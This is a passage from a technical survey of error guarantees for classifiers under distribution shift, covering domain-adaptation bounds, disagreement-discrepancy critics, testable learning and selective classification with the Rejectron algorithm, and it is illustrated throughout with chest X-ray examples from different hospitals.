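Two threshold rules disagree exactly on the scores between their thresholds. For this class, the discrepancy is therefore the largest difference between source and target in the share of patients whose scores fall in any interval. Suppose source scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while 60 per cent of target patients score above 0.5, with scores spread evenly within each half. The discrepancy is then 0.1.

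Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every rule $h$ in the class satisfies

$$L_T(h) \leq L_S(h) + \mathrm{disc} + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{g \in H}\,[\,L_S(g) + L_T(g)\,].$$

(They write the middle term as half of a divergence that is twice the discrepancy. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) introduced the name "discrepancy" in *Domain Adaptation* and extended the idea to other losses.) The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined error that a single rule can have at the two hospitals. The bound does not assume covariate shift or label shift.

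The proof takes three lines. Let $g$ be the rule with the smallest combined error. Then

$$\begin{aligned} L_T(h) &\leq L_T(g) + \Pr_T[h \neq g] \\ &\leq L_T(g) + \Pr_S[h \neq g] + \mathrm{disc} \\ &\leq L_T(g) + L_S(h) + L_S(g) + \mathrm{disc}. \end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because whenever $h$ is wrong about a target patient, either $g$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The second follows from the definition of the discrepancy. The third holds because when two rules disagree about a source patient, at least one of them is wrong.

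Suppose a program is wrong on 3.8 per cent of source patients, the discrepancy is 10 points, and some rule is wrong on 2 per cent of patients at each hospital. The target error is then at most $3.8 + 10 + 4 = 17.8$ per cent. The proof also works with source and target swapped, so the source error estimates the target error to within $\mathrm{disc} + \lambda$, which is 14 points here.

### The term that unlabelled images reveal

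The discrepancy depends only on inputs, so unlabelled X-rays from both hospitals are enough to estimate it if the class has finite VC dimension $d$. With $m$ X-rays from each hospital, the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues allows for a sampling error of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For threshold rules and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 19 points with 10,000 X-rays from each hospital and 2.3 points with a million. A class of VC dimension 1,000 needs about a billion from each for similar precision. The number of X-rays needed doesn't depend on how many different images are possible.

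Without a limit on the class of rules, the distance can't be estimated reliably from samples. Two samples of 1,000 X-rays from the same hospital will have no image in common, so the set of images in the first sample contains all of that sample and none of the second. A distance that considers every set of images would be at its maximum even though the distribution hasn't shifted. Rules from a class of finite VC dimension can't pick out arbitrary sets like this.

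Computing the discrepancy is hard because the evaluator has to find the pair of rules whose disagreements best separate source images from target images, which is intractable for most useful classes of rules. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) points out that an approximate search underestimates the distance, because it finds a pair that separates the images less well. This makes the estimate unsuitable for a certificate, which requires a distance that is, if anything, too large.

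### The term that they don't

Since $\lambda$ includes a target error, no quantity of unlabelled X-rays reveals it. One might hope to treat it as a small correction. But by definition $\lambda$ is at most $L_S(h) + L_T(h)$ for every rule in the class, so

$$\lambda - L_S(h) \;\leq\; L_T(h) \;\leq\; \lambda + L_S(h) + \mathrm{disc}.$$

If the source error and the discrepancy are both close to zero, which is the case that looks best to the evaluator, the target error is close to $\lambda$. Estimating the target error then roughly amounts to estimating $\lambda$, which the evaluator cannot observe.

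The bound is more useful for explaining when learning transfers. If one rule does well at both hospitals and the discrepancy is small, any program from the class that does well at the source will do well at the target. Ben-David and colleagues say that their bounds are relative to the error of the best joint rule, $\lambda$, not absolute. A hospital that wants a certificate has to get a value for $\lambda$ from somewhere else, such as medical knowledge.

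Two examples show how the bound can go wrong in practice. In the first, source scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at both hospitals the patients with pneumonia are exactly those who score at least 0.6. The program uses that threshold, so it makes no mistakes anywhere and $\lambda$ is 0. The target is a screening clinic where everybody scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 disagree about all the clinic's patients but only a tenth of the source's, so the discrepancy is 0.9. The bound is 90 per cent and the true error is 0. (The certificate from the previous section does much better here. No score is more than 10 times as common at the clinic, and 10 times a source error of 0 is 0. But that certificate assumes covariate shift.)

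In the second example, scores are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Source patients have only odd scores and target patients only even ones, perhaps because the two hospitals' software rounds differently, and each hospital's scores are all equally common. No source patient has pneumonia and every target patient does. Any interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even scores, so the discrepancy is only 0.002. A program that never reports pneumonia has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. Here $\lambda$ is 1, but the evaluator can't tell this from the data, which would be the same if every target patient were healthy. An evaluator who left $\lambda$ out would certify that the program's target error is at most 0.2 per cent.

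The bound is also loose when nothing shifts. If the best rule errs on 12 per cent of patients at both hospitals, $\lambda$ is 24 per cent and the bound for that rule is 36 per cent. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) reduces this to about 24 per cent by changing how the program is trained. The program must disagree with each rule $f$ in the class on at most slightly more source patients than $f$ gets wrong. It then disagrees with the best joint rule $g$ on at most about $L_S(g) + \mathrm{disc}$ of the target patients. Adding $g$'s own target error gives $\lambda + \mathrm{disc}$, without the separate source error. The discrepancy in this version compares rules only with the program, which can make it smaller too. The bound still includes $\lambda$, and a learner that tests the discrepancy and refuses to answer when it is large can't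 detect $\lambda$ either.

### Which assumptions are enough?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm could do without one of these terms. The algorithm gets labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and they consider three assumptions: a small discrepancy, a small $\lambda$, and covariate shift.

A small discrepancy and a small $\lambda$ are together enough for a low target error. A learner that minimises its source error gets that error down to at most about $\lambda$, so its target error is at most about $2\lambda + \mathrm{disc}$. The covariate shift assumption can't replace either condition.

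**Covariate shift and a small discrepancy.** These two conditions are not enough, as the odd and even scores show. No score occurs at both hospitals, so covariate shift holds both in a world where all target patients have pneumonia and in one where none do. Any program's errors in the two worlds add up to 1. So for any sample sizes, in at least one of them the algorithm outputs a program with error at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2. The theorem covers every class of finite VC dimension over an infinite set of inputs.

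**Covariate shift and a small $\lambda$.** Suppose source scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Patients who score between 94 and 98 have pneumonia, but those above 98 don't, because some other condition has whitened the image. The rule "report pneumonia from 94 upwards" errs on 2 per cent of source patients, and "never report pneumonia" errs on 4 per cent. At the target hospital everyone scores above 98, and, as with the odd and even digits, some fine detail ensures that no image occurs at both hospitals. If all the target's patients are healthy, the second rule is perfect there and $\lambda$ is 4 per cent. If they all have pneumonia, the first rule is perfect there and $\lambda$ is 2 per cent. A good joint rule exists in both cases, but the evaluator can't tell from the data which rule it is. The evaluator does at least have a warning, because the discrepancy is 98 points.

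These theorems are about learning, but they also rule out estimating the error, because in both constructions the program that never reports pneumonia has an error of either 0 or 1.

In the second construction, reweighting can also help the learner in one world and make it fail in the other. The reweighted learner relies on source patients who score above 98, all of whom are healthy, so it never reports pneumonia. Reweighting cuts the discrepancy from 98 points to nearly zero, but it raises $\lambda$ from 2 to 100 per cent in the world where the target's patients are ill. Stavropoulos warns that such an increase can be arbitrarily large.

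In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) estimate target error by reweighting the source. They choose the most even weights that make certain source averages equal to the target's. Matching the average score isn't enough. For example, scores of $-1$ and $+1$ in equal numbers have the same average as scores of $-2$ and $+2$, but an interval around 2 contains half of the second group and none of the first. If the matched averages are rich enough to describe every disagreement between rules in the class, the discrepancy falls to zero. The reweighted source error is then within $\lambda$ of the target error, with $\lambda$ computed for the reweighted source.

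Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. That is right for the worst case over labels when images never repeat. If source and target overlap, covariate shift makes the error identifiable, but Ben-David and Urner showed that the number of samples required may still be enormous when the weights are unknown.

### Bounds with numbers in them

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds for this problem and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound on data. Twenty-two of the bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, usually some version of $\lambda$. The other three avoid such a term if covariate shift holds and the source covers every target input.

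They then computed four bounds for neural networks on digit images and chest X-rays, in tasks designed to satisfy both conditions. All four exceeded 100 per cent, mainly because of the allowance for finite samples, which some of the bounds multiply by the measure of shift. Using part of the training data to choose a starting point close to the final network made some bounds tight. The tightest bound that an evaluator could compute used importance weights, which are difficult to estimate.

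### Searching for a rival classifier

The discrepancy covers every pair of rules in the class, but a hospital cares about one program. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore compare the program $h$ with one alternative $h'$ at a time:

$$\Delta(h,h') = \Pr_T[h \neq h'] - \Pr_S[h \neq h'].$$

If $y^*$ is the true labelling, the same at both hospitals, then $L_T(h) = L_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*)$ exactly. The evaluator doesn't know $y^*$, but can train a *critic*, a second classifier that agrees with the program on source images and disagrees with it on target images as much as possible. The key assumption is that the critic gets at least as far as the truth does: $\Delta(h,y^*) \leq \Delta(h,h')$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

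$$L_T(h) \leq \hat L_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

where the hats mark shares measured on $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target images that played no part in training. There is no VC dimension in the formula, because the evaluator tests one critic on fresh images.

Suppose a program is wrong on 4 per cent of source patients, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3 per cent of source images and 25 per cent of target images. With 10,000 images from each hospital and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is $4 + (25 - 3) + 3.4 = 29.4$ per cent, where 3.4 is the allowance for sampling error. If no critic can disagree with the program much more on target images than on source images, the bound stays close to the source error.

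In the screening clinic example, this approach lowers the bound from 90 to 50 per cent. The 90 per cent came from comparing thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, neither of which is the program's threshold of 0.6. A critic that classifies all the clinic's patients as positive needs a threshold of 0.1 or lower, so it disagrees with the program about at least half of the source patients.

The assumption takes the place of $\lambda$ and can fail in the same way. With odd and even scores, no threshold critic reaches a $\Delta$ above 0, while the true labeling has a $\Delta$ of 1. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. They defend it on the grounds that the true labels, unlike the critic, are not chosen to make a particular program fail. They also cite evidence that simple functions of a trained network's features can be accurate under large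 shifts.

They tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs and tumour slides, with $\delta = 0.01$. The critics were linear functions either of the network's internal features or of its *logits*, the scores it gives to each class. For networks from ordinary training and two of the adaptation methods, the results were:

| Critic uses | Shifts on which the bound held | Average distance from the true error |
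|---|---|---|
| Features | 100% | 28 points |
| Logits | 98.9% | 15 points |

A richer set of critics makes the assumption more likely to hold but loosens the bound. Methods that predict accuracy directly were closer, off by 7 to 11 points on average, but they underestimated the error on at least 70 per cent of the shifts. Small samples account for some of the bound's looseness. A few targets had only 68 images, and at that size the sampling term alone is about 19 points.

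The bound did worse on networks from *domain-adversarial* training, which penalises features that distinguish source from target. With logits, it held on only 75 per cent of those shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this. When source and target images are equally common, a critic with a $\Delta$ of 0.5 lets us identify an image's origin 75 per cent of the time by checking whether the critic agrees with the program. Training that hides the origin therefore also limits the $\Delta$ a critic can reach, whether or not the program is right about the target.

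Target labels can confirm the assumption afterwards. If the measured target error is far enough below the source error plus the critic's $\Delta$, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the shifts with at least 500 target images, this check confirmed the assumption for 55.7 per cent using features and 25.7 per cent using logits, and was inconclusive for the rest. The check provides evidence about past shifts, since a hospital with that many labels could count the model's mistakes directly.

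### Later tests

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found that critics can be needlessly pessimistic when source and target overlap, because they are trained both to agree and to disagree on similar images. Their method gives less weight to disagreement on target images that look like source images. With logits, and without domain-adversarial networks, it reduced the average distance from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the bound held on 93.4 per cent of shifts instead of 98.9. With $\delta = 0.01$, it should have held on 99 per cent. They also derive a version of the bound for hospitals that label images differently. This version adds $\lambda$, which they set to zero in their experiments because they have no target labels to compute it from.

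The critic's training can fail too. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, a critic that perfectly minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss may not have the largest $\Delta$. The best critic disagrees with the program wherever images are more common in the target than in the source. With ten classes, the loss makes the critic agree on images that are up to 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source. The bound is then too low. This problem doesn't arise for yes-or-no diagnoses.

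Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw. It gave the largest $\Delta$ of the losses compared in almost 80 per cent of 130 combinations of shift and network. The resulting bounds were more reliable than those from the original loss, but for small $\delta$ both still failed more often than $\delta$ allows. Some of the networks came from domain-adversarial training, which may explain part of the excess.

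They also altered target images to push the true error above the bound. Their loss held up better than the older ones, but they conclude that the assumptions behind such bounds may not always hold in practice. An attacker chooses the target to make a particular program fail, so Rosenfeld and Garg's main reason for trusting the critic no longer applies.

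## Can a learner certify its error on new data or decline to answer?

The bounds in the previous section apply to every hospital, however different its patients are. A learner that may decline has an easier task. It looks at a hospital's unlabelled X-rays and returns either a program with a guarantee or nothing, so its guarantee has to hold only at the hospitals it accepts.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turn this idea into a definition. The learner gets labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The source's inputs follow a distribution of a known kind, such as a bell curve in every direction, while the target may be anything. The learner either rejects, or accepts and returns a program $h$, and it must meet two conditions:

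- *Soundness:* for every target, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the learner accepts, then $L_T(h) \leq \psi(\lambda) + \varepsilon$.
- *Completeness:* if the target's inputs have the same distribution as the source's, the learner accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Here $\lambda$ is again the smallest combined error that one rule can have at the two hospitals, and $\psi$ is a fixed function of $\lambda$, such as $32\lambda$. Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects, which would be sound but useless. It still allows a learner to reject if the inputs have changed at all, even harmlessly.

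Soundness limits the probability that a learner accepts and returns a bad program, but it doesn't limit the share of acceptances that are bad. With $\delta = 0.05$, a learner may reject an unsuitable hospital in 95 runs out of 100 and return a useless program in the other five, in which case every acceptance is bad.

The guarantee still depends on $\lambda$. If the X-rays keep their distribution but every diagnosis is reversed, the learner must accept, and a program with a source error of 1 per cent has a target error of 99 per cent. The definition allows this because $\lambda$ is then 1. By comparing this case with one where nothing changes, Klivans and colleagues prove that the error guarantee must grow at least in proportion to $\lambda$ for any class that contains the opposite of each of its rules. Acceptance therefore yields an error estimate only with outside knowledge of $\lambda$.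 For instance, if one rule in the class is known to be right at both hospitals, the accepted program's error is at most $\varepsilon$.

This is not much of an advance in terms of samples, since the previous section's bound already gives about $2\lambda + \varepsilon$ to a learner that rejects when the discrepancy is large. But the new learners are much faster, because all known ways to compute the discrepancy take exponential time, even for *halfspaces*, the rules that report pneumonia when a weighted sum of $d$ features reaches a threshold.

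### Polynomials above and below the true rule

Write the two diagnoses as $+1$ and $-1$. Suppose that for each rule $f$ in the class there are two polynomials of degree at most $k$ with

$$p_{\text{down}}(x) \leq f(x) \leq p_{\text{up}}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

and that the squared gap between them averages at most $g$ over the source. Klivans and colleagues' learner takes three steps:

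1. It averages every product of up to $2k$ features over the target's inputs. If any of these averages, called *moments*, differs noticeably from the source's, it rejects.
2. Otherwise it fits a polynomial $p$ of degree $k$ to the source labels by least squares.
3. It accepts and returns the sign of $p$ as the diagnosis.

The squared difference between two polynomials of degree $k$ is a polynomial of degree at most $2k$, so the moments determine its average. Two polynomials that are close on the source are therefore close on any target that passes the test. The rule $f$ isn't a polynomial, but it lies between two polynomials at every input, including inputs the source never produces.

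Take the case where $f$ is right at both hospitals, and ignore sampling error. Least squares fits $f$ at least as well as $p_{\text{down}}$ does, so on the source the mean squared distance from $p$ to $f$ is at most $g$, and the one from $p$ to $p_{\text{down}}$ is at most $4g$. On the target,

$$\mathbb{E}_T[(p-f)^2] \leq 2\,\mathbb{E}_T[(p-p_{\text{down}})^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_T[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2] \leq 10g.$$

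If the sign is wrong, the squared distance is at least 1, so the target error is at most $10g$, or 5 per cent if $g$ is 0.005.

When no rule is perfect, the theorem guarantees an error of at most $32\lambda + \varepsilon$. If the best joint rule errs on 1 per cent of patients at each hospital, $\lambda$ is 0.02 and the bound is more than 64 per cent, which is higher than the 50 per cent error expected from tossing a coin.

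Suppose a clinic records 40 yes-or-no findings and the diagnosis depends on two of them. This rule is exactly a polynomial of degree 2, so there is no gap. There are about a trillion possible records, but the test compares only the frequencies of the 102,090 combinations of up to four findings and ignores every other difference between the hospitals. However, the theorem requires the moments to match to within $\varepsilon/(100B^2d^{4k})$, where $B$ limits the size of the polynomials' coefficients. For this clinic and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that tolerance is less than $10^{-15}$, and confirming such a match would take more than $10^{30}$ patients. The theorem shows how the effort grows with $d$, but a hospital could not use it as it stands.

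### Running times and the classes that resist

The running time depends heavily on the class, on the source's inputs and on whether some rule is perfect at both hospitals:

| Class | Source inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with threshold 0 | Log-concave, with equal variance in every direction | Any | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | $\lambda = 0$ | $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
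| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform yes-or-no findings | Any | $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform yes-or-no findings | Any | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

(Log-concave distributions include bell curves and even spreads over convex shapes. The tilde hides logarithmic factors.)

The two faster results for halfspaces rely on geometry. With two features and a threshold of 0, the boundary is a line through the origin. If the training data fix its direction to within one degree, the program can be wrong only about patients within one degree of the learned line. If source patients are spread evenly in all directions, 1.1 per cent of them fall in this region, which covers 4 degrees out of 360. A target with a similar share of patients in the region passes, however different it is elsewhere. A clinic that receives other doctors' borderline cases might have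 40 per cent of its patients there, and the learner would reject it.

This method fails when nearly everyone in the source is healthy, because the training sample may contain no positive cases and the boundary could then face in any direction. In that situation, Klivans and colleagues' learner answers "healthy" for everyone and matches moments up to a degree on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to ensure that few target patients are extreme in any direction.

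For other classes, certifying is far harder than learning. A *monotone* rule never changes its answer from "pneumonia" to "healthy" when a finding changes from absent to present. With uniform yes-or-no findings, an ordinary learner takes roughly $2^{\sqrt{d}}$ time to learn such rules. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for large $d$ and with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at most 0.1, a testable learner needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ samples from one of the two hospitals, even if some monotone rule is perfect at both. The same bound holds when the inputs are Gaussian and the rules answer "yes" inside a convex region.

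### Discrepancy near the learned program

The moment test compares source and target without reference to the program that the learner will return. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, train the program $h$ first and then test only what $h$ requires. For a set $N(h)$ of rules near $h$, they define the *localized discrepancy* as

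$$\sup_{f \in N(h)} \big(\Pr_T[h \neq f] - \Pr_S[h \neq f]\big).$$

Localized discrepancy is the largest value that Rosenfeld and Garg's $\Delta(h,f)$ takes as $f$ ranges over $N(h)$. A trained critic finds the value for one $f$, whereas a test of localized discrepancy proves that the value is small for every $f$ in $N(h)$. A smaller $N(h)$ makes the test easier, but the training method must then guarantee that $N(h)$ contains the true rule.

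If every rule in the class has polynomials above and below it, the test can take $N(h)$ to be the whole class. For labels of $\pm 1$, two rules disagree with probability $(1-\mathbb{E}[hf])/2$. Since $f$ lies between its two polynomials, $hf$ is at least $h\,p_{\text{up}} - (p_{\text{up}} - p_{\text{down}})$, and so

$$\Pr_T[h \neq f] \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathbb{E}_T[h\,p_{\text{up}}] + \mathbb{E}_T[p_{\text{up}} - p_{\text{down}}]\big).$$

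The right-hand side is a sum of averages of products of features, some of them multiplied by $h$'s answer. The evaluator can compute these averages without diagnoses. If the target's averages match the source's, the right-hand side is about the same at both hospitals. At the source, it is at most $\Pr_S[h \neq f]$ plus the average gap. So $h$ disagrees with each rule in the class on hardly more patients at the target than at the source.

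This argument uses the average gap instead of the earlier average squared gap, which allows polynomials of much lower degree for some classes. It also improves the error bound to $\lambda + \mathrm{opt} + O(\varepsilon)$, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest source error in the class. If the best joint rule errs on 1 per cent of patients at each hospital, then, ignoring the terms in $\varepsilon$, the bound falls from 64 per cent to at most 3 per cent.

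Chandrasekaran and colleagues also build learners that must accept many harmless shifts. For diagnoses that require $k$ weighted sums to pass their thresholds at once, a sufficiently accurate program can be wrong only about patients who are extreme or close to its own boundary. The hospital counts its patients in these two groups. The learner must accept every target that has few extreme patients in any direction and no heavy concentration of patients in a thin slice. The hospital's test takes time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$, while the developer's training takes time exponential in $k^5/\varepsilon$. But this version works only when $\lambda$ is exponentially small in $k/\varepsilon$, which allows almost no wrong labels.

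### What the strictest guarantee costs

Stavropoulos combines the training method from the previous section with Chandrasekaran and colleagues' test. This combination removes the term $\mathrm{opt}$ and lowers the error guarantee to $\lambda + \varepsilon$. Under the stricter definition, the fraction of target patients on which an accepted program disagrees with any rule in the class must be at most that rule's source error rate plus $\varepsilon$.

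The improved guarantee is also subject to lower bounds that did not apply to the older one. When nothing shifts, the older guarantee can be as weak as $3\,\mathrm{opt} + \varepsilon$. For halfspaces and Gaussian inputs, fast algorithms already achieve error within a factor slightly above 1 of $\mathrm{opt}$, so the known hardness of reaching $\mathrm{opt} + \varepsilon$ gave no lower bound for testable learning with the older guarantee. Stavropoulos shows that testable learning with the improved guarantee is at least as hard as agnostic learning. For halfspaces, any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent does, needs time $d^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$. The best known algorithm takes $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$.

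Stavropoulos also determines roughly how many samples this requires. The number depends on the class's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the class can match random labels on $m$ source inputs. If this complexity is at most about $\varepsilon$, then $m$ samples, times a power of $1/\varepsilon$, are enough. If it is well above $\varepsilon$, the learner needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ samples. The square root arises because the target might contain only $m$ fixed patients, drawn once from the source. The learner can't distinguish this target from the source until some patient appears twice, which takes about $\sqrt{m}$ draws. But a flexible class contains rules that behave quite differently on those $m$ patients than on the source as a whole.

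### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends testable learning to networks that predict a number, such as a severity score. With error measured as root mean squared error, an accepted network's target error is at most $\mathrm{opt} + \lambda + \varepsilon$.

The algorithm describes each patient by similarity to reference patients from both hospitals and predicts with a weighted sum of these similarities. The average squared difference between two such predictors depends on the data only through the averages of products of two similarities, so the learner compares these averages between source and target. This is the same moment test, but it compares far fewer averages than there are polynomial terms.

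For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (units with a smooth S-shaped response), the running time is polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the labels. The source's inputs must be bounded, and no polynomial of the features may be tiny for nearly all inputs and enormous for a few, because otherwise the test could fail without any shift. For more general networks, with $k$ units in the first hidden layer and $t$ layers of weights, the time is exponential in about $k^{1.5}\,2^{t-1}/\varepsilon$. This exponent is already 20,000 for 100 units, two layers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the result doesn't extend to the networks used to read X-rays.

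It also needs a limit on the target's labels, and unlabelled data can't confirm that this limit holds. The paper proves that some such limit is necessary. Under squared error, a few patients with extreme scores could dominate the average.

### Refusing single patients

Rejecting a whole hospital is wasteful if the program is unreliable for only a few of its patients. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the learner return a program $h$ and a set $A$ of inputs on which it answers. They assume that some rule $f$ in the class is right about every patient at both hospitals. They measure the share of target patients who get a wrong answer and the share of *source* patients for whom the program gives no answer. A *PQ learner* (P is the source and Q the target) keeps the sum of these two shares below $\varepsilon$ with high probability, for every source and every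 target.

No learner can guarantee few refusals at every target, because some targets do not overlap with the source at all. But a low refusal rate at the source does limit refusals among target patients whose images are not much rarer at the source. If the program refuses 3 per cent of source patients, then the patients it refuses whose images are at most twice as common at the target as at the source make up at most 6 per cent of all target patients.

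The error is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all target patients, including those who get no answer. A program that answers for 10 per cent of patients and is wrong for 2 per cent of all patients therefore meets a 2 per cent limit, even though a fifth of its answers are wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals to illustrate the trade-off between errors and refusals. Suppose a patient has pneumonia when an opacity score lies in some unknown interval, and all 10,000 training patients are healthy. The interval must then fit inside one gap between neighbouring training scores. Given 1,000 target patients, the learner declines to answer in any gap that contains more than 20 of them and answers "healthy" everywhere else. It therefore makes at most 20 mistakes, or 2 per cent. At most 47 gaps can contain more than 20 patients each, and the 47 widest gaps hold about 3 per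 cent of the source distribution on average. If the learner allows only 5 patients per gap, the maximum error falls to 0.5 per cent, but it may have to refuse 166 gaps, which hold up to about 8.5 per cent of the source distribution.

Their algorithm for general classes, *Rejectron*, works as follows:

1. Choose any rule $h$ in the class that fits the training labels.
2. Find another rule $c$ in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted target inputs as possible.
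3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target sample, refuse all inputs on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target sample, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The true rule $f$ is always a candidate for $c$, because it agrees with $h$ on the training data. So when Rejectron stops, the accepted inputs that $h$ gets wrong make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target sample. Rejectron never refuses a training example, and only a few rules define the region it refuses, so that region is unlikely to contain much of the source distribution.

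The search in step 2 resembles the training of Rosenfeld and Garg's critic. But because the true classifier is assumed to be in the class here, the search is guaranteed to cover it. The algorithm also declines to predict for the disputed patients instead of adding them to an error bound.

With $n$ labelled source examples, $n$ unlabelled target inputs and VC dimension $d$, Rejectron refuses at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the source and errs on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of the target, where

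$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million of each and $\delta = 0.05$, these limits are 1.5 and 3.1 per cent for intervals, and 34 and 68 per cent for a class of VC dimension 1,000. In general, an error on the order of $\varepsilon$ comes with a refusal rate of up to about $d/(n\varepsilon)$. No algorithm can get the sum of the error and refusal rates much below $\sqrt{d/n}$ for every class, even with unlimited target inputs, whereas ordinary learning gets its error down to about $d/n$ when the class contains a perfect rule.

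Wrong labels weaken the guarantee. If the best rule errs on a share $\eta$ of patients at both hospitals, the sum can't be guaranteed to be smaller than order $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is 10 per cent for $\eta = 0.01$. Rejectron also needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, and many simple classes have no fast one.

### Can a detector recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A detector that sees one X-ray at a time and was trained only on source X-rays can't guarantee low error on every target. It must leave most source images unflagged, and a target may consist entirely of unflagged images that the program gets wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attacker who finds one such image and submits it repeatedly. Each copy looks normal on its own, so the attack is visible only in the batch as a whole. The detector also can't flag every image missing from the training sample, because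 nearly every new source image is missing from it too. Its designer has to assume something about how unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones.

A sample from the target helps, but overlap between source and target limits how well any detector can tell them apart. The *total variation distance* between source and target is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. If a detector flags a share $a$ of source patients, it flags at most $a$ plus this distance of target patients. In the earlier example, with 10 per cent bedside images at the source and 90 per cent at the target, the distance is 80 percentage points. A detector that flags bedside images raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of source patients and misses 10 per cent of target patients. No detector can get the sum of these two rates below 20 per cent, however much data it learns from.

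The program may also classify unfamiliar images correctly. At the screening clinic in the previous section, everybody scored between 0.1 and 0.2 and the true threshold was 0.6. A detector could flag all the clinic's patients, but it would also flag a tenth of the source's. With ample training data, Rejectron would refuse none of the clinic's patients, because every threshold that fits that data lies close to 0.6 and gives them the same diagnosis.

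Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. They used a variant of Rejectron that needs no labels. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on training inputs but disagree on many target inputs. It refused mostly capitals and was accurate on the letters it accepted. In another test, it refused mostly repeated copies of images that the classifier got wrong. They warn against using such methods where the training data underrepresent a group of people, since the refusals may fall mainly on that group.

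### Rejecting hospitals and refusing patients

A learner that can refuse to answer for single patients can also reject a whole hospital if it refuses too many of that hospital's patients. If the inputs haven't changed, refusals are rare and the learner accepts the hospital.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse for learners that work with any source distribution. Suppose a testable learner accepts 99 per cent of the time when it gets 1,000 source inputs in place of target inputs, and 9 per cent of the time when it gets 1,000 real target inputs. If the source inputs are replaced with target inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 90 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.09 points. At that position, the learner's decision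 gives a very weak test of whether a single input comes from the source or the target.

The reduction combines many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions. The program uses the testable learner's answers in regions where that learner accepts. It declines to answer in regions that contain almost only target patients. It may give any answer in regions that contain almost only source patients, because they contain hardly any target patients.

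The equivalence transfers known hardness results from PQ learning to testable learning. For arbitrary source distributions, testable learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning rules of the form "one of these lists of findings is entirely present", which has no known efficient algorithm despite decades of work. So unless such an algorithm exists, fast testable learners for halfspaces need assumptions about the source. Klivans and colleagues also show that if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target, it can learn halfspaces efficiently from any source and decline to answer for individual patients.

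For yes-or-no findings that are uniformly distributed at the source, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns such lists and can decline to answer for individual patients. It runs in time $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$ for rules of size $s$ and constant error, while the best earlier bound had about $\sqrt{s}$ in the exponent. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a set of inputs that is much more common at the target than at the source, and declines to answer on that set.

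They also allow for wrong labels. Split $\lambda$ into the best joint rule's source error $\lambda_S$ and target error $\lambda_T$. If the program refuses at most a share $\eta$ of source patients, its error on accepted target patients, again as a share of all target patients, is at most

$$\lambda_T + \frac{\lambda_S + \mathrm{opt}}{\eta} + \varepsilon.$$

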